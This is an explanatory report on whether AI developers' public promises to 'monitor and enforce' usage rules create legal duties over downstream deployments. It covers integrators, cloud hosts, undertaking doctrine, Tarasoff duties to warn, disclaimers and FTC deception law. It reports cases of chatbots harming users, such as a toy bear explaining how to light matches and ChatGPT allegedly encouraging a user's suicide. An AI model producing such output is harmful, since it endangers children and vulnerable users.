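# How AI developers should state the limits of their duty of care over downstream deployments

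## Who stands downstream of a model, and what monitoring can mean

Companies that train AI models publish rules on what people may do with them. Other companies build products on these models, from customer-service chatbots to toys, and the rules apply to many products whose use the model's developer cannot observe. Suppose a parent hears a child's talking bear explain how to light a match. The toymaker's website names the model inside the bear, and on the developer's website the parent finds a rule against exposing children to dangerous content and a promise to monitor and enforce the rules. When the parent complains to the developer, an employee replies that the company has no record of the toymaker as a customer and has never received any of the bear's conversations, so nobody there could have noticed the breach.

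Two real toys come close to this. Veltman (2025), in *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, reported that OpenAI had suspended the account of FoloToy, the Singapore maker of a bear called Kumma, after the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer nonprofit, found the bear telling testers where to find matches and how to light them. OpenAI could find no account for another toymaker, Alilo. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an OpenAI representative said the company had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from Alilo's domain on its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends text to a model and receives text back. OpenAI was still investigating, and any traffic from Alilo's toys might have arrived under somebody else's account or through another company's servers.

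### The parties

A developer trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. A downstream deployment is any use of the model in a product or system that the developer does not operate. An integrator builds its own product on a developer's model, as FoloToy did. A cloud host, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, runs developers' models on its own machines for its own customers. Users talk to the finished product. A third party is anyone the product affects who has no contract with the developer. Some third parties use the product, like the toy buyer's child, and others never do, like the victim of an attack that a user planned with a chatbot's help.

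One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a seller of models and the operator of a chatbot. Amazon trains its own models and also hosts its competitors' models. The public therefore cannot tell from a company's name what the company can see, because that depends on its role in the particular product.

Legal definitions divide the chain differently. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies the parties using the definitions in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. A toymaker that sells a talking bear under its own brand would probably count as the bear's provider, even if it never trained a model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act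 has a separate category for those who provide the underlying model. In this report, "developer" always means the company that trained the model.

The parties in a deployment chain all have a limited view of it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds guardrails and its own company's information. Each can generally see and control only the part it manages. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that companies further down the chain often know little about what happens above them. Several deployers may also work in sequence or side by side, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture. These papers describe how such chains are structured, but they do not measure how much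 any given company sees.

This was less of a problem with older, single-purpose AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the maker and the buyer of a single-purpose system often built it together, so both could foresee how it might do harm. With a general-purpose model, integrators and adapters come between the developer and the buyer, and they change the product. An adapter who trains a model further on new data produces a derivative model, which may behave quite differently from the one the developer tested.

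### Five routes from one developer

A hypothetical developer, Wexcombe, offers a single model by every common route. One route is to publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without Wexcombe's servers. Developers call a model released this way an open-weight model.

| Route | Who runs the model | What Wexcombe can see | What stays out of its sight |
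|---|---|---|---|
| Wexcombe's own app | Wexcombe | The account, the whole conversation, earlier conversations | What the user does away from the app |
| Wexcombe's API, which a customer uses for its own work | Wexcombe | The customer's account, the text of each request and reply | What the customer does with the replies |
| Cloud host | The host | Whatever the host agrees to pass on, perhaps only totals | The customers and their text, unless the host shares them |
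| Integrator's product | Wexcombe or a host, depending on where the integrator buys access | At best, the integrator's account and the text that its product sends | The people using the product, their ages, the integrator's own filters |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with the hardware | Downloads from its own site | All conversations, and most derivative models |

The table shows the most that Wexcombe could see. A real developer may keep and read far less, because some contracts bar it from storing the text.

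Outsiders are probably most easily misled when an integrator builds the model into a product. Suppose the toymaker buys access through Wexcombe's API. A child's question about matches then reaches Wexcombe under the toymaker's account, mixed in with questions from every other child who owns the bear. The wording may suggest a child, but Wexcombe has no record of the user's age and no way to contact a parent. Its bluntest remedy is to close the account, which would disable every bear. Now suppose the toymaker buys the same model from a cloud host. The host receives the text, and Wexcombe may receive none of it. A Wexcombe employee could search the company's records and truthfully report that the toymaker is not a customer, even though the bear uses Wexcombe's model.

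Some developers have begun trying to identify the intermediaries between them and end users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require a platform to get the company's approval before giving others direct access to OpenAI's models. This requirement does not apply to the much larger group of applications that only use a model to power their own features.

Developers can pass rules down the chain more easily than the means of checking compliance. Databricks, a data platform, reprints OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its own documentation. Enforcing those rules takes more work than reprinting them because it requires building a system, and a host that carries many models has many sets of rules to enforce. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers across 127 kinds of prohibited use. At the time, Amazon's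 cloud service offered models from seven of these developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories. Klyman found little evidence that hosts were using the available tools to enforce developers' rules, though they may do more now.

### Six meanings of "we monitor"

After the Kumma report, an OpenAI spokesperson told Veltman that the company's rules apply to every developer using its API, and that "we monitor and enforce them". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes what this involves: software that looks for violations, reports from users, staff who may review flagged content, and penalties such as warnings or closed accounts. Anthropic's Transparency Hub uses a similar phrase, "Post-Deployment Monitoring", as the heading for a different subject, which is how the company updates its usage policy and its classifiers (programs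 that sort text into categories such as harmful or harmless), and how outsiders can report vulnerabilities.

People use "monitoring" for at least six activities. A developer can have a rule, vet customers before giving them access, or run automated detection, which is software that scans prompts or outputs for signs of misuse. It can also have a person read what the software flags and decide what it shows (human review), take enforcement action against an account, or warn someone outside the company, such as the police or a family. Each of the first five can exist without the next.

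A developer can have rules for customers without vetting them. After the Kumma episode, PIRG tried signing up as a customer of five developers. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, only for details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI used to require customers to register their applications, but according to its policy changelog, it dropped that requirement in November 2022 and turned to automated and manual checks for violations instead. Anyone who remembers the older system could wrongly assume that OpenAI approved the bear.

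A longer list of prohibited uses also doesn't show that a developer can monitor more. In Klyman's sample, developers of open-weight models prohibited 24.5 uses on average and other developers prohibited 20, although the open-weight developers had the fewest ways to check for violations. The numbers vary so widely within each group that the difference between the averages may mean little. Klyman's suggestion that companies can easily prohibit uses when they cannot enforce the prohibitions is still worth considering.

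A developer can vet its customers without being able to monitor how they use its model. Klyman lists a German developer, Aleph Alpha, that supplied its model's weights for customers to run on their own premises. Such a developer can question a customer closely before signing the contract, but it sees none of the traffic afterwards.

Automated detection can exist without human review. For example, a filter can block a reply without anyone reading the exchange. Where a company employs reviewers, they mostly see what the software has picked out. OpenAI writes in *Combating online child sexual exploitation* that expert review happens only when a classifier flags possible abuse. Experts therefore don't review a conversation that the classifier misses, however many reviewers the company employs.

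Human review often ends without enforcement, as it should, because many flags are false alarms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps for ChatGPT, the company's own app. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it as low risk, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. When they find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. This sequence does not describe what happens to a toymaker's API traffic, for which OpenAI has far less context.

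A company can enforce its rules without alerting outside authorities, as OpenAI did before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had not told the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirmed that software had detected the account, people had reviewed it, and the company had banned it, but the reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. The government of British Columbia has since sued, asserting that a single telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C.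 sues OpenAI*). No court has ruled on that claim. A company in OpenAI's position could truthfully have said "we monitor and enforce" throughout, but a town resident who took that to mean someone would call the police would have been wrong.

A developer can also deliberately choose not to warn. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The company does warn police in some cases, but the public can't tell how often a dangerous conversation leads to a warning. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, observed that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no count of the users or conversations behind the referrals.

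A company also doesn't have to do the six activities in order. For example, OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's testers had found the problem, so the suspension is good evidence of enforcement, but not that detection worked on the bear's traffic.

Company terms also reserve rights to review, which resemble monitoring but are none of the six. In its *Service terms*, OpenAI states that it may review or remove third-party apps inside ChatGPT but has no obligation to. It reserves a similar right in its terms for the developers of those apps. A company could include such a clause whether it inspected every app daily or had never opened one.

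### Duty, coverage and false assurance

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that American courts now tend to define it broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others. They usually do not require anyone to prevent harm by a third party, with exceptions such as when the defendant made the danger worse. Choi adds that some courts might find that a developer owes no duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen at release, and that the developer's argument is stronger if someone else has retrained the model. But a company can also take on a duty it would not otherwise have by assuming a protective task, through a promise or through its conduct. Lawyers call this an undertaking, and a public statement about monitoring may amount to one.

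How much a developer promises with such a sentence depends on the monitoring's coverage, meaning the users, routes and models it applies to. Each of the six activities has its own coverage. A developer might have a rule for all five routes, automated detection on its app and API, and human review only on the app. That developer could truthfully say "We monitor for child safety", but the bear's owner couldn't learn from this which kinds of monitoring apply to the bear.

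The likely result is false assurance, in which words or conduct lead people to believe wrongly that someone is protecting them, even if nobody has lied. This does harm because people then give up other precautions. The parent stops listening in, or the toymaker decides not to build a filter because it assumes the developer has one.

A developer worried about such beliefs can limit its duty or describe honestly where its protection ends. These are easy to confuse because both involve saying what the company does not do. Meta's licence for its Llama models, which Klyman quotes, requires users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. The third party cannot learn from that clause whether anyone is monitoring that use. A developer could also state, without changing its legal position, that it cannot see what people do with downloaded weights.

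How far a developer should be able to limit its duty is contested. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that software providers have sometimes made users manage risks they lack practical control over. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it could neither know about nor control. The second argument gives a developer a fair claim to a narrower duty on routes where it sees no traffic, but that claim is much weaker if the developer has let the parent and the toymaker believe it was monitoring that traffic. A statement about monitoring therefore has to address separately what the developer may disclaim and how plainly it must describe what it cannot see.

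## When a public promise of oversight creates a legal duty

The common law, which English and American judges have built up case by case, mostly leaves people free to ignore a danger they did not create. A hiker who sees one stranger attack another and walks on owes the victim no compensation. Section 314 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that binds nobody until a court adopts it, states this rule. Under section 315, people also have no duty to control someone else's conduct unless a special relationship, such as a jailer's with a prisoner, makes them responsible for the attacker or the victim.

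Judges have defended the rule partly because an order to help strangers restricts a person's liberty more than an order not to hurt them. Courts would also find it hard to decide which of many bystanders to hold liable. Lord Hoffmann called this the "why pick on me?" argument in the English case *Stovin v Wise* (1996).

An AI developer cannot always claim, as a bystander could, that it has no duty to protect others, because it made the model. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) start from the rule that everyone owes reasonable care to anyone their own activities foreseeably put at risk. They think a developer could plausibly be liable if it released a powerful model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal used it to write a destructive computer worm. But they expect courts to disagree about such cases. Some courts may treat the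 criminal's act as an intervening cause that relieves the developer of liability, and some have shielded gun makers even from liability for misuse that the makers could foresee.

That argument concerns how a developer built and released its model. A public promise to monitor supports a separate claim, that the developer took on monitoring and did it badly. The promise matters most when the model was reasonably safe at release and the harm came from a user the developer could have noticed.

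### Sections 323 and 324A

Offering people protection can leave them worse off than never offering it. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The US Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard had been free not to run a lighthouse there, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

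The Restatement has two rules for such undertakings. Section 323 applies when the defendant offered the protective service to the person who later got hurt. Section 324A applies when the defendant offered it to somebody else, as a security firm does when a landlord hires it to guard tenants.

| What the injured person must show | Section 323 | Section 324A |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking | The defendant undertook, free or for pay, to provide a service to the injured person | The defendant undertook, free or for pay, to provide a service to someone else |
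| Protective purpose | The defendant should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect the injured person or their property | The same, for a third person or their property |
| Carelessness | The defendant did not take reasonable care in performing the service | The same |
| Harm | Physical harm resulted | The same |
| One further link | Increased risk, or reliance by the injured person | Increased risk, taking over a duty owed to the third person, or reliance by either the third person or the one who received the service |

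Many claims fail on the requirement in the last row. To decide whether the defendant increased the risk, courts generally compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never offered to help. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man was hurt in a collision at a junction where builders had agreed to install traffic lights but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court found no duty, because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous than it already was.

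A defendant can also take over a duty that someone else already owed. For instance, a landlord who owes tenants reasonable security might hand the whole task to a security firm. Many American courts treat this condition as met only if the defendant replaced the other party's efforts, so a firm that only added checks to the landlord's own would not meet it.

Reliance means someone changed their behaviour because of the undertaking. The tenants might have stopped fitting their own locks, or the landlord might have dismissed its own guards. Reliance by either is enough under Section 324A, so a tenant who had never heard of the security firm could still sue if the landlord had relied on it.

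Even when a plaintiff meets one of these conditions, the duty covers only the task the defendant took on. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the toxicity of silicones for the implants' maker, Dow Corning. The California Supreme Court held that this general research was not an undertaking to make the implants safe.

The Restatement (Second) left open whether a bare promise creates a duty when the defendant never begins to carry it out. The Restatement (Third) accepts that it can if someone relies on the promise. This matters for AI because a developer may announce monitoring in general terms when it cannot monitor some deployment routes.

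### Published claims of supervision in English law

English judges usually ask whether the defendant assumed responsibility for protecting the claimant. The closest English authority on published claims of oversight is *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019). Some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the operator of a copper mine and its British parent company, Vedanta, alleging that discharges from the mine had poisoned their water. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether they had an arguable case that an English court could hear.

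In the Vedanta case, Lord Briggs said that owning a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent company responsible for harm the subsidiary causes. The parent may become responsible if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations. It may also become responsible if it claims in published materials to supervise them, even if it does not. On that reasoning, failing to supervise could itself breach the duty. Lord Briggs gave weight to documents in which Vedanta claimed to set environmental standards for its subsidiaries and to implement them through training, monitoring and enforcement. OpenAI's statement that "we monitor and enforce" closely resembles those claims.

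In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Nigerian communities to proceed with claims against Shell over oil spills from a subsidiary's pipelines. The Court of Appeal had doubted that a parent could acquire a duty by issuing policies for its whole group, but the Supreme Court rejected any such general limit. It also held that formal control is only a starting point, because a parent can control a subsidiary and leave it alone, or help run an activity it does not formally control. Neither *Okpabi* nor the earlier *Vedanta* decision found a parent liable, and Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

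A developer resembles a parent company in some respects. It publishes standards for operations that other companies run, claims expertise that those companies may lack, and has no contract with the people at risk. The Supreme Court also applied ordinary negligence principles to the parents' liability, so a claimant could try the same argument against a company that wasn't a parent.

But Vedanta owned most of the mining company and could demand its records or replace its managers. Wexcombe, the hypothetical developer, can't do either to a toymaker, and may not even know the toymaker exists if it buys access from a cloud host. Vedanta's documents also referred to the particular mine, while a developer's sentence about enforcement covers more products than the developer could list. A judge could reasonably doubt that such a sentence accepts responsibility for each of them. The developer is in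 a worse position than the parent company in one respect, because it made the component that produced the harmful words.

A more recent case narrows the grounds for such a duty in English law. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), officers attended an accident on an icy road, put up a warning sign, then took it down and left before a fatal collision. The Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty to the driver who died, because on the alleged facts they had not made matters worse. But it accepted that a duty can arise when a defendant discourages someone else from giving protection and knew or should have known that it would do so. A developer that falsely claims to monitor deployments could discourage a toymaker from building its own filter in this way.

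### Testing "we monitor and enforce"

Suppose a toymaker pays to use the API of Wexcombe, an AI developer, for a talking bear, and a child is burned after the bear explains how to light a match. On its website, Wexcombe bans exposing children to dangerous content and says "we monitor and enforce our rules". Wexcombe's software scans the bear's traffic.

Under section 324A, the child's lawyers would first have to show that Wexcombe undertook a service for somebody else, most plausibly the toymaker. Wexcombe does scan the traffic, so it has gone beyond a bare promise. It could answer that it scans to protect its own business. Insurers have often won with a similar argument after inspecting factories to set premiums. The published sentence weakens this answer, though, because it presented the scanning to the public as a safeguard. The rule about children also makes the protective purpose easy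 to prove.

Proving carelessness requires more evidence. Software that misses one conversation may still be reasonable, and Wexcombe never promised to catch everything. The child's case would be much stronger if employees had ignored flags on the bear's traffic for months, or if someone had switched the scanner off for that account.

The child must then satisfy one of the three alternative conditions. The child would probably struggle to show increased risk, because a scanner that misses the conversation leaves the bear as dangerous as it would have been with no scanner. It would also be hard to show that Wexcombe took over the toymaker's duty to provide a reasonably safe toy, because a general sentence on a website doesn't relieve the toymaker of that duty. That might change if Wexcombe's sales staff had told the toymaker that Wexcombe would handle moderation.

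The remaining question is reliance. If the parent first read Wexcombe's website after the accident, the parent cannot have relied on the sentence. The toymaker's reliance may be easier to prove, and section 324A lets the child's claim rest on it. An internal email in which the toymaker's engineers dropped a planned filter because "the API is monitored" would be valuable evidence. Wexcombe could reply that no competent toymaker would drop its only filter because of one general sentence.

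If the toymaker buys the same model from a cloud host that sends Wexcombe no conversations, Wexcombe has not begun to monitor the bear. The claim then depends on the published promise and on someone's reasonable reliance on it. In England, the child could also cite Lord Briggs's remark about supervision that a company claims but does not carry out. That remark concerned subsidiaries, and applying it to an unrelated company's customers would extend it considerably.

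The undertaking argument is weakest for the victim of a user's crime. Such victims have usually never read the developer's policies, and the police or their neighbours have rarely changed their precautions because of those policies. Without reliance, a victim must show that careless monitoring increased the danger or that the developer had taken over somebody else's duty. So the American rules give the most protection to people whose integrator relied on the developer, and rather little to the general public.

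A direct promise to an identified person fits the rules much better. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes an April 2026 complaint, *Doe v. OpenAI*, by a woman whose former partner was stalking her. She alleges that she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised "appropriate action" and then did nothing. A claim under section 323 seems natural here, but in the blog's summary her lawyers instead rely on negligent entrustment (carelessly letting a dangerous person use something), product liability, negligent design, failure to warn and unfair competition.

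The need for physical harm may explain the choice. The Volokh Conspiracy is sceptical of most of her claims because the harm appears to be emotional distress, which negligence law compensates only in limited circumstances. It also objects on constitutional grounds that American courts have repeatedly refused to hold publishers and broadcasters negligent for the content of protected speech, and that the same principle may apply to a model's output. That objection is stronger against a claim about what ChatGPT wrote than against a claim about a broken promise to act.

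*Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009) suggests another way to sue over the broken promise. A woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive allegedly promised to have them removed. A federal appeals court held that section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content, barred her negligent-undertaking claim. But the court allowed her to pursue promissory estoppel, a claim to enforce a promise on which someone has relied. Lawyers dispute whether section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the text, so an AI developer cannot assume that the statute would bar a negligent-undertaking claim against it.

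### The undertaking claim in *Lines v. OpenAI*

One lawsuit against OpenAI includes a negligent-undertaking claim, but the claim does not concern public promises of monitoring. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint dated 1 July 2026, Lines alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He survived. The undertaking claim is the last of seven and names only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

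Lines's lawyers argue that OpenAI owed consumers a duty to make its products safe and had given internal teams the job of testing them. Altman then allegedly took over that work before the release of the model GPT-4o and cut months of safety testing to days to launch ahead of a competitor. On this theory, Altman became personally liable both because he did the work carelessly, which increased the risk to consumers, and because he had taken over a duty that OpenAI owed them. These two grounds correspond to the first two conditions of section 324A. The lawyers do not allege reliance under this claim, and they cite no statement that OpenAI monitors its users. A stray reference to "Sam's death" suggests that they adapted the text from another complaint.

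Lines also alleges, under California's unfair competition law, that OpenAI promoted safety features it knew routinely failed. In the failure-to-warn claim, Tech Justice Law argues that displaying crisis-line numbers while continuing to engage with suicidal users gave a false impression of safety. It also cites OpenAI's moderation systems in that claim as evidence that the company knew about specific dangers. A plaintiff can therefore cite a developer's monitoring as evidence against it without proving that anyone relied on a promise to monitor.

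These are allegations in an opening document and have no legal authority, but the claim against Altman is still a useful model for a downstream case. An integrator's injured customer could argue that the developer took over the integrator's safety work, if the evidence showed that it had actually done so.

### The argument from *Tarasoff*

A developer could also have a duty to warn because of what it knows, regardless of what it has promised. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told clinicians at a university hospital that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who released him, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists who conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient is likely to attack someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim if they could reasonably identify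 that person.

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, reports that 29 American states now require therapists to warn or protect threatened people and that another 17 permit them to do so. California put its rule into statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists there can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police.

Lior argues that courts could impose a narrower duty to warn on AI companies. The companies already run software that flags dangerous conversations, and staff review some of the flags. A company that learns of a serious threat through this process has special knowledge about someone it has a continuing relationship with. Lior adds that chatbot companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients, so a warning would breach a weaker obligation. Lior cites as a possible case for this duty a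 lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after long exchanges with Google's Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it.

The point about confidentiality removes one obstacle to a duty but is not a reason to impose one. In *Tarasoff*, the court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, in which a trained professional assesses and treats one person. Most users of a general chatbot have no such relationship with anyone at the company. OpenAI has made this objection in court. In filings in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, it denied that it owed the special duty to warn that applies to psychotherapists, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI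 argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

False alarms are a serious practical difficulty. Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence and that many people use violent language online. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and that software and reviewers together flag 90 of them. If they also wrongly flag one in 10,000 harmless users, the company will report about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than 1% of its reports will concern a real attacker. A higher threshold for reporting would spare most of the innocent users but miss more of the attackers.

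It may also be unclear whom the company should warn. Tarasoff's killer had identified the victim, but a user who writes about shooting people at a school may name nobody. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and did so soon after the county released him. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn the local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A company could still call the police in such a case, but *Thompson* makes it harder to argue that California law requires the company to do so.

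The privacy objection is mainly about scale. A therapist has a limited number of patients, while a chatbot company holds intimate conversations with millions of people. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch everyone and would give governments a way to get what the companies find. Lior proposes letting staff read only the conversations that software flags. This limits how much employees read, though the software must still scan every conversation.

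The privacy ruling in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits doesn't settle when a company may report a living user who has done nothing yet. A California judge ordered the release of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). IT之家 reported that the judge was not persuaded by OpenAI's reliance on the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. The order concerned court records after a crime, and by then no individual or public body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in them.

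Those lawsuits may not settle California's duty to warn either. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they raise questions of that province's law and public policy. If the judge agrees, a Canadian court will decide what OpenAI owed the victims.

A duty based on knowledge would cover downstream deployments unevenly. Wexcombe's staff could read a threat sent through the API but might have no name to give the police. Courts would have little reason to apply *Tarasoff* where a cloud host passes on only totals, or where a user has downloaded the weights, unless someone reported the danger to Wexcombe directly.

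### What a disclaimer can do

A developer can limit what it undertakes with a disclaimer. If Wexcombe writes "we scan traffic on our API, but we receive no conversations from cloud hosts", it has made no promise about the bear that runs through a cloud host. The limit applies to strangers as well as customers, so the child's lawyers cannot hold Wexcombe to an undertaking it never gave, even if the child's family has agreed to nothing.

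The same sentence can defeat a claim of reasonable reliance. A toymaker that had read it could hardly argue that it left out a filter because it expected Wexcombe to catch dangerous replies. This works only if the people who see the promise also see the limit. If Wexcombe puts "we monitor and enforce" on its child-safety page and the limit deep in its terms of service, a court could still find that a parent reasonably relied on the page.

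A clause such as "you agree that we are not liable" depends on agreement, so it may bind the toymaker that signed the contract, but it does not bind the child or a neighbour whose house burns down. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a general duty of care to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that a contract can sometimes limit this duty but is not its source. An indemnity, in which the toymaker agrees to cover Wexcombe's legal costs, changes who finally pays but does not affect the child's claim.

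The leading English case on disclaimed advice is *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. An advertising agency asked whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank replied favourably but "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges held that a person who gives careless advice can owe a duty to someone who relies on it, even without a contract. The bank escaped liability because it had refused responsibility in the same letter as the advice.

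A developer could cite *Hedley Byrne* against an integrator that lost money after reading a clearly qualified statement about monitoring. The case would help much less against an injured child. The advertising agency in that case had received the disclaimer and could have looked for better information, but the child had no such choice. Parliament has since restricted the use of notices to exclude liability for negligence, most strictly for death and personal injury.

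In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a draft statement on liability for AI harms. The draft generally applies existing law. An AI system has no legal personality, so an injured person must look for a human or a company that owed a duty. The statement cannot bind a court, but in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019) a High Court judge adopted the Taskforce's earlier analysis of cryptoassets. If judges follow the AI statement too, they will probably decide a case about promises to monitor by applying earlier cases such as *Vedanta* and *Hedley Byrne*.

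### Is it safer to say less?

A cautious lawyer might, with some reason, advise Wexcombe to remove every public reference to monitoring. Without a published promise, the child's lawyers lose the simplest evidence of an undertaking, and nobody can claim to have relied on it. Specific promises also add legal risk, because a company that promises human review within 24 hours gives opposing lawyers a standard to measure it against.

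Silence would protect Wexcombe only from claims that depend on its words. An undertaking can also arise from conduct. If Wexcombe had warned the toymaker about dangerous replies for a year and then stopped without notice, the toymaker might have come to depend on the warnings, as sailors did on the lighthouse. Silence also wouldn't affect the general duty to build and release a model with reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. If other developers routinely scan API traffic for danger to children, Wexcombe may have to explain why it doesn't, regardless of what it has said on its website.

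A company might stop monitoring so that it never acquires the knowledge that a duty to warn could depend on. Lior recognises that an overly broad duty would create this incentive, but expects courts to reject wilful blindness when there is clear evidence of serious harm. That is a prediction, and a developer that never had access to the traffic would be in a better position than one that chose to stop monitoring it.

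A shorter statement can also commit a developer to more. "We monitor and enforce" sets no limit on the route, type of harm or kind of review. "We scan API traffic for sexual content involving children, and we do not receive conversations from cloud hosts" commits Wexcombe to much less. If a developer says anything about monitoring, the specific version is probably safer, provided it is true and stays up to date.

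The specific version carries a real legal risk. By admitting that it cannot see conversations on some routes, Wexcombe gives a plaintiff evidence that it knew about the gap and supplied the model for toys anyway. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that companies' acknowledgements of possible misuse help show that the misuse was foreseeable. But public warnings from outside experts help show the same thing, so Wexcombe would gain only a little by keeping quiet. It would also lose its best answer to a toymaker that claims to have relied on its monitoring.

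## Statutes on misleading safety claims and on duties that cannot be disclaimed

A lawsuit over a broken promise of monitoring usually fails unless somebody relied on the promise. But a consumer-protection agency can act against a misleading statement on a developer's website before anyone is hurt, and without showing that anyone relied on it. Legislatures have also given developers some duties that apply regardless of what the developers publish.

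### The FTC's test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC (2016), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

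Suppose Wexcombe writes "we monitor and enforce our rules" on a page for parents but scans only the traffic on its own API. This may deceive parents by omission, because those whose child's bear runs through a cloud host will probably think the sentence covers the bear. The FTC would consider how an ordinary parent reads the claim, and a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable readers. Materiality would be easy to show, since the FTC generally presumes that safety claims matter to buyers.

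Complete failure to deliver is a simpler case. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC listed "failure to perform promised services" among the practices condemned in earlier cases. A developer that advertised human review but employed no reviewers would fit that description. In 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL Labs, the maker of an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely claiming that its AI filtered out cyberbullying. NGL settled, agreeing to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to people under 18, so no court decided whether the claim was deceptive.

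The FTC's staff advise against relying on a footnote, such as one about cloud hosts, to fix a claim like Wexcombe's. The FTC's 2013 guide to online advertising, *.com Disclosures*, recommends building a limit into the claim itself where practical, and otherwise placing it as close to the claim as possible. In separate guidance, the FTC says that consumers should not have to hunt for a disclosure. The FTC also warns, in a passage that FindLaw quotes, that advertisers cannot use fine print to contradict other statements in an ad or to clear up a misimpression.

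Regulators and courts judge an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, and most readers form that impression from the headline. A footnote can add detail to an accurate claim, such as the hours when reviewers work. But a headline claim such as "we monitor every product built on our models" is still misleading if a footnote excludes half of those products.

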